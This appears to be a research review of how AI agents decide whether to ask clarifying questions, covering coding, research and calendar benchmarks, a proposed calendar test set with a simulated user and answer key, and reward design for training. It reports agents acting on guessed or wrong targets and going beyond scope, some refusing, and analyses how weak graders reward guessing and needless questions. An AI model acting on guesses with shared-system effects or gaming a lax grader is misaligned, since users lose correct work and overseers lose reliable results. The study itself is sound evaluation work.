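*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents become more careful when a mistake could do more harm. Its 69 tasks involve routine work on software systems, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service. Each task has 32 wordings with the same correct action. The wordings vary in how clearly they state the action, how clearly they identify its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect shared systems. The agents ran without approval prompts, and nobody answered their questions.

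Unclear targets lowered performance the most. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were correct and stayed within bounds. With the vaguest targets, such as "the old one" when several things fitted, the figure was 8.6%. Agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but they still acted in about 60% of runs.

Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could have spread to shared or production systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would have been contained (65.5%). Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent something specific to ask about, whereas an instruction can be dangerous without missing any information.

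A calendar agent with the same habit would guess the date of a court deadline as readily as the date for watering the plants. We don't know whether calendar agents do this, because the experiment didn't cover ambiguous times and conveyed the danger only through the wording. A calendar harness can check whether an event has guests or a cancellation fee and require more certainty before the agent books it, instead of relying on the model to be more careful.

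### The same model in different harnesses

Ji and colleagues also ran two of the models they tested in more than one harness. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, but in 10.5% of runs in OpenCode, an open alternative.

| Model and harness | Asked | Acted correctly | Acted on the wrong target or went too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 44.5% | 21.4% | 27.0% |
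| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 38.3% | 19.8% | 27.9% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 31.8% | 15.5% | 32.6% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 10.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4 in OpenCode | 1.7% | 36.8% | 46.3% |

In most of the remaining runs, the agents refused or stopped after making a plan or doing a trial run. Ji and colleagues think Codex may prompt more questions because it gives the model an explicit way to ask the user, but they didn't test this.

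Codex-5.1-mini made wrong or excessive changes in about 32% of runs in both harnesses, even though it asked questions three times as often in the Codex harness. Its share of correct actions was also ten percentage points lower there. The extra questions therefore seem to have replaced trial runs and correct actions more than bad guesses. Answers to them might have led to further successes, but these results don't suggest that the Codex harness made the agent ask when it should.

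Huang and colleagues tested agents in four harnesses. Averaged over the six kinds of incomplete instruction, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs in one harness, NullClaw, and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. Among those three, the choice of model made more difference than the choice of harness.

A model's score therefore doesn't show how a calendar product built on it will behave. The same model could ask which date "next Friday" means in one app and guess in another that gives it no easy way to reach the user.

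### Agents that assume and agents that don't notice

An agent that doesn't ask may have noticed the ambiguity and chosen a reading, or missed it. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) distinguished between the two in agents that search the web and write long, referenced answers. The team first studied how three junior researchers had reworded unsuccessful questions. In 45% of 176 cases the first attempt had lacked limits such as a period or place, and in 37% it had lacked a precise technical term. The team then removed such details from questions in three existing benchmarks and classified how three agents responded.

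These are the results for the vaguest versions of 499 questions from the largest benchmark:

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

Agents noticed missing information more often on another benchmark. DR Tulu stated an assumption in 51.0% of runs but asked a clarifying question in only 1.0%. The agents were not told that a question might be incomplete, so this test is stricter than the yoga task.

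The vaguest questions lowered the agents' scores by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and benchmark, but the share of citations that supported their claims didn't fall significantly. An answer could therefore be well sourced and still address the wrong question, much like a silent error in a calendar. When the operation was left out of a question about a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy, DR Tulu's answer shifted towards bleeding in the lungs.

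The low rates of asking may not carry over to scheduling. A research agent can cover several interpretations in one long answer, but a calendar agent usually has to choose a single date. Users may also expect to leave a research agent alone for a while, whereas someone who has just typed a calendar request is often still there to answer a question.

### Too many questions

Most findings so far are about agents that fail to ask, partly because many of the tests contain few clear instructions, where asking would be unnecessary. An exception is the 70 versions in which Pu and colleagues found that agents could infer the missing detail.

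In 20 of the 100 tool-use versions, other agents had managed without the answer. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs across all 100, so even if every run without a question was among those 20 versions, it still asked in about 85% of its runs on them. Each of its questions also raised success on these tasks by less than half as much as a question from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Pu and colleagues used another language model to look for faults in the runs that contained questions. It flagged over-asking in 38% of GPT-5.2's runs and 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's, and too little clarification in 21% and 31% respectively, so a model that asks a lot can still fail to clarify something important. The most common fault was poor wording, usually because the agent had packed several questions into one. Combining questions can be reasonable for a calendar agent, since asking which Friday and which time zone the user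 means in one message interrupts them only once, but each part should be easy to answer.

The agents' instructions can change how often they ask. In another experiment, Pu and colleagues added a note about the user to the instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows the results of 300 runs with each note, with the gain measured in points of partial credit:

| What the agent knew about the user | Questions asked | Gain from asking |
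|---|---|---|
| Very busy, to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Sitting there, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

Without a note, the agent asked 62 more questions than it did for the busy user and gained another 6.6 points. When the user was waiting, it asked a further 80 questions and gained only 2.3 more points, about a quarter as much per question. A calendar agent could use the same method, with a note that the user is in a meeting or has just sent the request. But the warning about the busy user also suppressed some useful questions, so such a warning works better if the agent can save its questions for later than if it has to guess.

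Kirmayr and colleagues count needless questions as failures, which makes their overall scores fairer to agents that avoid such questions. However, they don't publish the number of needless questions separately, so readers can't tell from the scores whether agents more often ask needlessly or fail to ask when they should.

### Does doubt predict when a question is needed?

An agent's confidence must be calibrated to help it decide when to ask. The benchmarks above score agents' actions, so they test calibration only indirectly.

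Some results suggest that agents can tell when they need help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the question tool 0.99 times per run when the missing detail was essential and the user was waiting, and 0.22 times when the detail could be inferred and the user was busy. These conditions differ in both the need for the detail and the user's availability, but Pu and colleagues describe a gradual decline in question use between them.

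The research agents' stated assumptions may also indicate which gaps were hard to fill. In three of the four conditions that Wen and colleagues compared, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that showed no sign of noticing a gap. The agents probably noticed the gaps that were hardest to fill, as Wen and colleagues also suggest, since stating an assumption is unlikely to have made the answers worse. If so, an agent's expressed doubt is a useful warning, and its mistake is to carry on without asking. The comparison doesn't show whether stated assumptions would help in a calendar, because no user had the chance to correct them.

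Other results are less encouraging. Huang and colleagues estimated that in most of the failures that complete instructions would have prevented, the agent hadn't asked for clarification. It had asked in 37.0% of these failures when the goal was missing, 12.7% when the goal was ambiguous and 4.2% when a restriction was missing.

Wen and colleagues found that when details were missing, agents' searches generally contained a larger share of words that came from neither the user's question nor anything the agents had already searched for or read. They suggest that this share could reveal a gap without relying on the model's own confidence, though they haven't tested it as a trigger for questions. A calendar harness could make a similar check before it creates an event. If the agent enters 18 December and no message, calendar entry or known habit points to the 18th rather than the 11th, the date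 is a guess, even if the model is confident.

### When to ask during a booking

Agents also have to ask at the right time. In the experiment by Gulati and colleagues, clarifying an unclear goal had lost most of its benefit by 30% of the way through a task. Booking a call may take only about six steps, so an agent could reach that point at its second look-up.

The agent can still read the user's mail and calendar before asking. Late answers probably lose value because the agent has already built on a wrong assumption, and reading doesn't commit it to one. It should consider asking before the first step that depends on the doubtful detail, especially if other people will see the result.

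For the London call, the agent can read the mail, check both Fridays in both time zones, and then ask about anything still unclear. If it compares ten guests' calendars for the 18th before asking, and the user meant the 11th, that work is wasted.

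## How can calendar cases test whether an agent asks at the right times?

To score an agent's questions, testers need to know which instructions needed clarification, and that is often a matter of opinion. *MIRA-Math* (2026), a benchmark of mathematics problems with facts left out, notes that many clarification tests involve subjective ambiguity, which makes it hard to give exact credit for a particular question. Pu and colleagues ran agents on their shortened tasks and sorted the tasks by whether the missing detail mattered. For many time instructions, a short program can check beforehand whether there is more than one reading.

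### What a program can label

The program lists every moment when clocks in that place show the requested clock time. If there are two, the time is ambiguous. The program should also check that each moment converts back to the requested clock time and that the two moments differ, since many of the pairs in *When 1+1 ≠ 2* are the same moment listed twice.

For "Remind me in three months", the program compares the dates it gets by rounding down and by rounding up. The two dates differ if the user gives the instruction on 30 November 2026, but not on 28 November.

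A program can list two dates for "next weekend", but testers need a survey to learn how many people mean each. Testers simulating British users who write early in the week could use YouGov's figures to decide how many of them mean the coming weekend.

Even with clock changes, the program shows only that there are two readings. Whether the agent should ask also depends on the context and on the harm a mistake would do, so testers have to include both in each case.

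### A matched set of cases

Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues built something similar for agents that analyze data, in *Ambig-DS* (2026). They made an ambiguous version of each of 112 clear tasks. In one task, the agent has to predict the number of bicycles rented. For the ambiguous version, they renamed the "count" column "val_1", added a plausible decoy called "val_2" and asked the agent to predict "value".

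People and language models checked each twin against four conditions. The twin had to have at least two reasonable readings, and those readings had to remain plausible after a look at the data. The choice between them had to change what a competent solver would do, and the rest of the task had to stay the same. When the agents could not ask, they chose the wrong column in 39% to 63% of the tasks with two possible columns.

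This section proposes a set of calendar cases that no agent has been tested on yet. In the first case, a user in New York writes on Friday 30 October 2026, "Remind me at 1:30 a.m. on Sunday to join the Riyadh call." Eight people will be on the call, and nothing in the user's mail or calendar gives its time. The clocks go back that Sunday, so 1:30 a.m. happens twice in New York, at 8:30 and 9:30 a.m. in Riyadh. The agent should ask which one the user means. Setting both reminders could wake the user an hour early, because the call might be at the second 1:30.

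If the user sends the same message a week later, it refers to 8 November, when 1:30 happens only once. The other versions change one more thing at a time:

| Version | What is different | What the agent should do | Shortcut it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, high stakes | The original message, for 1 November | Ask which 1:30 | Never asking |
| Clear | The date is 8 November | Set the reminder | Asking about any time in the middle of the night |
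| Clear, with a time zone | As above, but the user writes "1:30 a.m. New York time" | Set the reminder | Asking whenever a message mentions a time zone |
| Settled by context | 1 November, with an email that puts the call at 9:30 in Riyadh | Set it for the second 1:30 | Asking on every clock-change date without looking anything up |
| Same action | 1 November, but the user asks, "Am I free at 1:30 a.m. on Sunday?" and has nothing on all night | Say yes | Asking whenever there are two readings |
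| Ambiguous, low stakes | 1 November, but the reminder is to move laundry to the dryer | Choose one and say which | Asking whenever it is unsure, however little a mistake matters |

Ji and colleagues found that coding agents acted almost as readily when a mistake could spread as when it couldn't. The low-stakes version also tests whether a calendar agent does the same.

An agent could still do well by learning to ask whenever the date is 1 November. To prevent this, the set needs the same sentence from users in London, where the clocks went back on 25 October. In London, 1:30 is ambiguous on 25 October and clear on 1 November, while the reverse is true in New York. The set can also include a user in Vancouver, because an agent that asks about 1:30 on 1 November there is probably using the rules from before British Columbia's change.

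People should also write several wordings of each message, because the fine-tuned models in *When 1+1 ≠ 2* did much worse on realistic questions than on generated ones.

Finally, testers should run each ambiguous case twice, with the user meaning the first 1:30 in one run and the second in the other. An agent that always picks the first will then be right exactly half the time. With only one run, an agent can pass by guessing. *EgoUseBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate websites, includes a review of 78 successful runs on tasks designed to need clarification. The agent chose an item while at least two still fitted the request in 69 of those runs, and had received an answer that settled the choice in only three.

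### The simulated user

Having people answer questions in thousands of runs would be slow and expensive, so the test needs a simulated user, a program that answers the agent's questions in the user's place. The program is given the user's intention, which the agent can't see. It should answer truthfully and reveal only what the agent asks about.

A test can keep the simulated user's answers consistent by preparing them in advance. *ClarEval* (2026), a test for coding agents, gives its simulated user a table of topics and replies, so every model that asks about a topic gets the same answer. *Learning to Ask* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares the agent's question with an expected one. If the two are similar enough, the agent gets the prepared answer. Otherwise, the simulated user says they can't provide more information. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026)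 uses a language model to identify what the question is about and word the reply, while fixed rules determine what the simulated user reveals.

In the Riyadh reminder case, if the agent asked, "Before or after the clocks go back?", the simulated user would answer, "After." If it asked, "Is there anything else I should know?", the user would say no. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a more cooperative simulated user responded to such general questions by revealing the next hidden detail. During training, the agent soon asked almost nothing but these questions, so the researchers switched to a stricter simulated user.

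The simulated user needs a reason for the reminder as well as a time. Most real users won't have thought about the clock change, so they may not understand the question "The first or the second 1:30?" A user who knows only that the call is at 9:30 in Riyadh might reply, "What do you mean?" The agent would then have to explain, or ask what time the call is in Riyadh.

In some cases, the user's reply should be unclear or late. If the user answers "the normal one", the agent should ask again in different words. If the user doesn't answer before Sunday, the agent should set the reminder for the first 1:30, because getting up early is better than missing the call.

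Existing tests suggest that it matters when users contradict themselves or refuse to clarify. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find out which of several things a user meant. With a cooperative user, Qwen 3.5 Flash succeeded 71% of the time and asked roughly one question. With a user who contradicted themselves, it succeeded 67% of the time and asked more than two. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) included users who refused to clarify. The right response was to answer anyway, which the ten models did in only 15% to 73% of cases.

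### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the customer in 165 customer service tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with the models. Tests with most of the general-purpose models overestimated how well the agent performed with people.

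The simulated customers tended to be more polite than people and to give more details at once. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. In a calendar test, a simulated user like this might volunteer that the call is at 9:30 in Riyadh, so the agent would never need to ask. Fixed rules about what the simulated user reveals prevent this, but they don't make its wording or patience realistic. When Zhou and colleagues told a model to behave more like the people they had studied, its overall similarity to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, though they tested this on only 50 tasks.

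Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks by how often an agent had completed them with a simulated customer. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the simulated rates came from five runs per task. Still, testers can't correct simulated scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

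In the full set of shopping tasks, the same agent's success rate also ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the customer. Among real users, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A test with a single simulated user would not show these differences.

A simulated user may not follow its instructions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) reports a manual check of eight ambiguous cases. When a language model with 3 billion parameters played the user, its reply fitted its hidden intention in one case, while a model with 7 billion parameters did so in all eight. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), researchers told the simulated user to reveal one hidden detail at a time, but 20% to 31% of its answers revealed two or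 more. Testers should therefore read a sample of the replies before trusting the scores.

Clarifying questions can also make real users less likely to report an assistant's later mistakes. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), 180 people read answers from an assistant, some of which contained errors. They reported 38% of the errors when the assistant had asked nothing, but only 30% when it had asked clarifying questions first. If calendar users do the same, they will catch fewer mistakes in a confirmation after answering a question. A test with a simulated user that always checks equally carefully would therefore make asking look slightly better than it is.

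Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents' ranking stays the same. For the calendar cases, this smaller set should include every version in the table.

### Four measures

A test must first define what counts as a question. Huang and colleagues counted any explicit request to the user for information or permission that the task needed, even if the agent carried on without waiting. They didn't count private reasoning, or doubt expressed without a request. A calendar test should be stricter, because asking after the invitations have gone out is too late. The question should also have to distinguish between the possible readings, so asking what to call the reminder wouldn't count when the agent needs to know which of the two 1:30s the user meant.

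The proposed test has four measures:

- **Questions asked when needed:** the share of cases requiring a question in which the agent asks a suitable one before it acts.
- **Questions asked when not needed:** the share of all other cases in which it asks anything.
- **Wrong bookings:** the number of events or reminders that don't match what the user meant.
- **Total expected cost:** the time users spend on questions plus the time lost through wrong bookings, averaged over the possible intentions.

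Suppose a test has 100 instructions, of which 20 need a question and 80 are clear. A question takes one minute, a wrong booking wastes 60, and a guess between two readings is right half the time. Agents A and B both ask 20 questions:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Always asks | Never asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked when needed | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Asked when not needed | 2 of 80 | 16 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
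| Expected wrong bookings | 1 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total expected cost** | 80 minutes | 500 minutes | 100 minutes | 600 minutes |
| **Cost if only 1 instruction in 100 needs a question** | 6 minutes | 44 minutes | 100 minutes | 30 minutes |

Agent B asks about one in five instructions, whether or not it needs to, so its mistakes are six times as serious in total as Agent A's. Counting questions alone would not show this difference.

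The last row applies the same rates to a more ordinary mix of instructions. Always asking is nearly as good as Agent A in the test because so many of the cases are ambiguous, but it is the worst choice in the ordinary mix, where never asking beats Agent B. Testers should therefore publish the first two measures separately, so that others can recalculate the last row for their own users.

Real models show similar differences. In the experiments by Ta and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast and Nemotron 3 Super both asked about 1.15 questions per conversation, but Grok found the right meaning 80% of the time and Nemotron 71%. Grok scored 0.59 overall and Nemotron 0.46. These scores start from success and subtract penalties and an amount that depends on how much text the model produces. A calendar test should count people's time instead of text.

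None of the four measures shows whether a question caused a success, since the agent might have succeeded without it. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a question's value by continuing a task several times from the same point. In some runs the agent gets the answer to the question, and in the others it proceeds as it normally would. The question's value is the difference in results between the two groups of runs.

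### What the matched set can't show

A set of test cases can't show how often people give ambiguous instructions, because testers choose how many ambiguous cases to include. Wang and colleagues had ten volunteers write 1,000 requests for various software tools. Of the requests with a problem, 56.0% lacked essential information and only 11.3% could refer to more than one thing. Zhang and colleagues examined 16,596 sessions from an agent product in use. Among the sessions on which their two judges agreed, 23.7% had some mismatch between what users said and what they meant. Neither study was specific to calendars.

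The 60 minutes for a missed call is also an assumption. Testers can check whether the ranking of agents changes when they use 10 or 300 minutes instead, but they can't learn the true figure from the test.

Every simulated user in the set also has a definite intention, but a real user may not have chosen between the two 1:30s until the agent asks. Zhang and colleagues let a question change what their simulated user wants, and some of the calendar cases could do the same.

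Above all, the set can't show whether an agent that asks well about times also asks well about other things. An agent may have learned about clock changes without learning to notice when a request to "send Sam the report" could refer to two people or two files. Stoisser and colleagues found that how often agents asked varied widely even within data analysis. When told to ask sparingly, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked in 94% of tasks with two possible columns and in none of the clear versions. Under the same instructions, GPT-5.4 never asked when the scoring rule was missing, and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in only 5% of those tasks. The two kinds of task came from different benchmarks, so the missing detail may not be the only reason for the difference.

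To find out whether skill at asking carries over from calendar cases to other tasks, researchers would have to give the same agents the calendar set and unrelated tests, such as the computer tasks in *AM-BENCH*, and see whether the agents that do best on the calendar set also do best on the other tests. For an agent trained on calendar cases, they would also need its scores on the unrelated tests from before the training.

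## How can training reward asking at the right times?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and a grader gives each attempt a numerical score called a reward. Training then adjusts the model to behave more like it did in the attempts with the highest rewards.

The matched calendar cases could serve as the training tasks, because a program can compare each booking with what the simulated user meant. Choosing the reward is harder. The agent learns to do whatever earns the most reward, so a badly chosen reward can make it ask about everything or about nothing.

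### What an agent learns from a reward

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for acting correctly without asking, *a* for acting correctly after asking, and 0 for an error. If it assigns probability *p* to the more likely reading, guessing earns *p* on average. Asking earns *a*, assuming the user answers correctly. Asking therefore earns more than guessing when *p* is below *a*.

*Clarification as Supervision* (Gkountouras and Titov, 2025) used this tiered reward with a = 0.7. With that value, an agent that is 71% sure which weekend the user means should guess, and one that is 69% sure should ask. This threshold is the same whatever the stakes, because a wrong hospital appointment and a wrong reminder to water the plants both earn 0. The rule for deciding without training gave thresholds of 98.3% for a meeting and 50% for a minor reminder, so no single value of a suits both.

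Their experiment doesn't show whether an agent can learn to ask, because they didn't train the model that asks. One model described an image in words, and a second model, which couldn't see the image, used the description to solve a mathematics problem. The second model could ask about missing details during training, but only the first was trained, and it received more reward when its description made questions unnecessary. Average accuracy rose by 3.3 or 4.4 percentage points, depending on which model wrote the descriptions. For a calendar agent, the equivalent would be training users to write clearer instructions.

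To make the stakes count, the reward needs a penalty that varies. Suppose a correct action earns 1, an error earns −L, and a question costs c. A guess then earns p − (1 − p)L on average, and asking earns 1 − c. The agent should ask when

(1 − p)(1 + L) > c

The left side is what the agent expects to lose by guessing. It guesses wrong with probability 1 − p, and then it misses the reward of 1 and incurs the penalty L. For a British user's "next weekend", p is 0.71. If L = 1 and c = 0.2, the left side is 0.58, which is greater than c, so the agent should ask.

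Training can even reward a harmless error. If the agent still receives 0.5 for setting a laundry reminder for the wrong time, L is −0.5. The left side falls to 0.145, so the agent should guess.

When an agent can ask several questions, the reward also has to limit how many it asks. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* that without a penalty for length, an agent could keep asking questions forever, because every answer makes a correct result more likely. One remedy they describe is to multiply the final reward by a number below 1 for each question asked.

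Take the London call, with a 60% chance that the user means the 11th and an 80% chance that "3" is New York time. If the multiplier is 0.7, the agent's options earn the following on average:

| What the agent does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Guesses both | 0.48 |
| Asks which Friday, then guesses the time zone | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| Asks two questions, one after the other | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |
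| Asks both in one message | 0.7 |

An agent trained this way would learn to put both questions in one message. That suits this case, but the same incentive would also lead it to put six questions in one message unless each question had its own penalty. With a multiplier of 0.9, two separate questions would earn a reward of 0.81 and be well worth asking.

### When the grader misses errors

So far, the grader has recognized every mistake. Suppose instead that it catches only a share d of them and rewards the rest as successes. A guess then earns 1 − d(1 − p)(1 + L) on average, so the agent should ask only when

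d(1 − p)(1 + L) > c

In the "next weekend" example, the left side is 0.58 if the grader catches every error. If it catches only 30% of them, the left side falls to 0.17, which is less than the 0.2 penalty for asking a question. Training rewards guessing over asking when the grader catches less than about 34% of errors, even though a wrong weekend is just as bad for the user.

The tiered reward is just as vulnerable. With a = 0.7 and a grader that catches 30% of errors, a guess earns at least 0.7 on average however unsure the agent is, so the agent would never gain by asking.

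It is easy to accidentally build a grader that misses calendar events booked on the wrong date. If the grader only checks that the calendar tool returned a confirmation, it will miss every event booked on the wrong Friday, because the tool confirms those too. A user rating collected right after the agent replies "Done" will also miss most of these errors.

Trainers could raise the penalty to make up for missed errors. At d = 0.3, a penalty of about 5.7 instead of 1 restores the original threshold. This works only if the grader misses all kinds of error equally often, which it probably won't. It may catch every reminder set for 31 April but miss almost every meeting booked on the wrong Friday. The agent would then learn to ask when it risks the first kind of error and guess when it risks the second. Simulated cases avoid this problem because the grader is given the date the user meant.

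### Scoring the question

Some researchers reward the agent for asking a good question, as well as or instead of getting the task right. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) built a benchmark called AskBench and a matching reward. They had a language model take ordinary exam questions in mathematics, medicine and other subjects, remove details or make them vague, and write a checklist of what was missing from each question. A second set of questions kept all the details but added false claims for the agent to correct.

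During training, another language model plays the user, revealing only what the agent asks for, and grades each message:

| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gives its answer before the last turn | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the checklist | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of it | 1.0 |
| Answers correctly on the last turn | 1.0 |
| Answers wrongly on the last turn | −1.0 |
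| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

For the London call, the checklist might include which Friday is meant and the time zone. Asking about both would earn 1.0, and asking only about the Friday would earn 0.8. Asking what to call the event would lower the reward by 0.8.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions with missing details. Its accuracy on the incomplete questions rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. It obtained everything on the checklist before answering in 67.9% of cases, up from 21.4%. It kept asking after the checklist was complete in only 3.0% of cases.

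But the reward also favors unnecessary questions. An early answer scores −2.0 even if it is right. If the rewards add up over a conversation, an irrelevant question followed by a wrong answer scores −1.8, which is still better. This does little harm in training, where every question has something missing. If the same scheme graded a clear instruction with an empty checklist, though, the agent would score higher by asking a pointless question than by doing the task immediately.

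*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the work of a calendar agent, with an agent that makes restaurant, hotel and train bookings in conversation. One part of the reward checks that the agent has put its private reasoning and its question between the right markers. For the other part, a language model rates the question for qualities such as relevance and specificity. The reward doesn't depend on whether the booking succeeds.

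Even so, the share of successful conversations rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. A simpler method, which trained the model on pairs of conversations with and without clarification, reached 45.7%. That difference is well within the margin of error, so the examples may have mattered as much as the reward.

A reply without a question can earn only part of the first reward, and the second part does not discourage needless questions. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that this could lead an agent to ask long or repetitive questions in other settings. They also trained and tested on conversations derived from the same part of one dataset, so the improvement may be less general than it looks.

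### Scoring the answer's effect

A well-phrased question can still be useless. One way to detect this is to measure whether the user's reply makes the right answer easier to predict. *CIGAsk*, the method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, does so with a fixed copy of the language model:

information gain = log P(right answer, with the reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply)

Suppose the copy gives the 18th a probability of 0.4 before the user's reply and 0.9 after it. The gain is log(0.9/0.4), or about 0.81. If the agent had asked for a title instead, the probability would have stayed at 0.4 and the gain would have been zero. CIGAsk multiplies the gain by 0.3 and adds the result to a score for the final answer.

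The gain rewards a good question but doesn't penalize an agent for failing to ask one. CIGAsk therefore adds a second term, which depends on whether people had labeled the instruction ambiguous:

| | Agent asks | Agent doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear instruction | −0.3 | 0 |

If the agent assigns probability q to the instruction being ambiguous, asking earns an expected 0.6q − 0.3 from this term and not asking earns −0.3q. Before the training algorithm rescales the rewards, this term alone favors asking whenever q is above one third. A symmetric version, with +0.3 for leaving a clear instruction alone, would raise the threshold to one half.

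The main training data were questions about company accounts, and about 16% of them were ambiguous. In one example, a user asked for a tax figure from a table that covered 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for "more context", got no new information and gave the wrong amount. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

After training, the 7-billion-parameter model asked about 87.3% of ambiguous questions and 26.0% of clear ones. Removing either term shows what it contributed:

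| Reward | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions | Answer score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| Without information gain | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Without the ambiguity term | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Neither, only the final answer | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |

The ambiguity term contributed most to making the agent ask, while information gain improved the answers it gave afterwards. Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

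*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* applies a similar reward to agents that handle shop orders and airline bookings in the τ-Bench simulation. A small separate model, the clarifier, monitors the agent's tool calls and can ask the user a question after each one. Its reward is the increase in the probability of the user's true goal, averaged over the words that describe that goal, or zero if it doesn't ask.

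The researchers trained the clarifier only on shop tasks and tested it with five different agents. The average success rate rose from 23.6% without a clarifier to 27.3% with the trained one, which averaged 1.2 questions per task. A larger, untrained clarifier averaged 2.6 questions per task, and the success rate with it was 23.0%, slightly lower than with no clarifier. The trained clarifier improved success more on airline tasks, which were not part of its training, than on shop tasks.

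This arrangement would need to change for a calendar. The clarifier checks what the tools return for signs of trouble, such as a failed search. A booking at the wrong time can go through without any such sign, so the clarifier would have to step in before the booking is made.

### Comparing asking with carrying on

A question that reveals a lot about the user may still not help the agent decide. *CLEAT* (Huang et al.) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would tell the agent something about the user, but the answer wouldn't favor either flight. Asking when the user has to arrive could settle the choice.

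CLEAT detects this by comparing continuations from the same point, and it uses the comparison as the reward. Typically, two continuations start with one question, one starts with a different question, and in the other two the agent carries on as it normally would. The reward for each continuation that starts with a question is its result minus the average result of those without one. If the agent would have booked the right Friday anyway, the question gets no reward.

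The same results train a small controller that predicts how much each possible question would help. In use, the agent asks the question with the highest predicted benefit if that benefit is above zero. The value of a question can change during training, because the agent gets better both at using answers and at managing without them. When the researchers stopped updating the controller early, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 percentage points.

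Huang and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-4B on IN3, a set of instructions, some of which lack important details. The trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions. Across both vague and clear instructions, it chose correctly between asking and proceeding 83.95% of the time, up from 65.7% before training. They also trained the same model with the information-gain reward from the τ-Bench work, and it chose correctly only 66.7% of the time. That reward had produced better results in its original setting, so the comparison may partly reflect how well it suited the new tasks.

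CLEAT would need two changes for a calendar. First, it would have to penalize questions for the user's time they take. It currently applies no penalty unless the benchmark sets one, so the agent learns to ask even when the expected benefit is tiny. Second, the agent chooses from a list of possible questions, and the prompt that generates this list would have to cover phrases with more than one meaning as well as missing information. The published prompt covers missing information and excludes anything the user has already provided, so a question about "next Friday" might never appear on the list, because the user did give a day.

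### Asking always and asking never

An agent can earn a good reward by asking every time if the training set contains too many ambiguous cases. Suppose a share g of the cases is ambiguous, and the agent hasn't yet learned to tell them from the clear ones. Asking every time lowers its average reward by c, and never asking lowers it by g(1 − p)(1 + L). With two equally likely readings (p = 0.5), L = 1 and c = 0.2, the agent earns more by asking every time if more than 20% of the cases are ambiguous, but more by never asking if only 1% are.

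The agent has to learn the difference between the cases to beat both strategies. Clear instructions in the training set make that worthwhile, and clear instructions in the test show whether it has happened. Three of the five designs have such a test:

| Training | Asked when the instruction was vague | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, before training | 64.7% | 0% |
| The same model after training on missing details | 94.1% | 37.5% |
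| CIGAsk with Qwen2.5-7B | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| CIGAsk with Gemma-2-9B | 81.3% | 3.1% |
| CLEAT with Qwen3-4B | 85.6% | More than 16% |

The last figure follows from the two that Huang and colleagues give. The agent judged 85.6% of the vague instructions correctly but only 83.95% of all instructions, so it must have judged less than 83.95% of the clear ones correctly.

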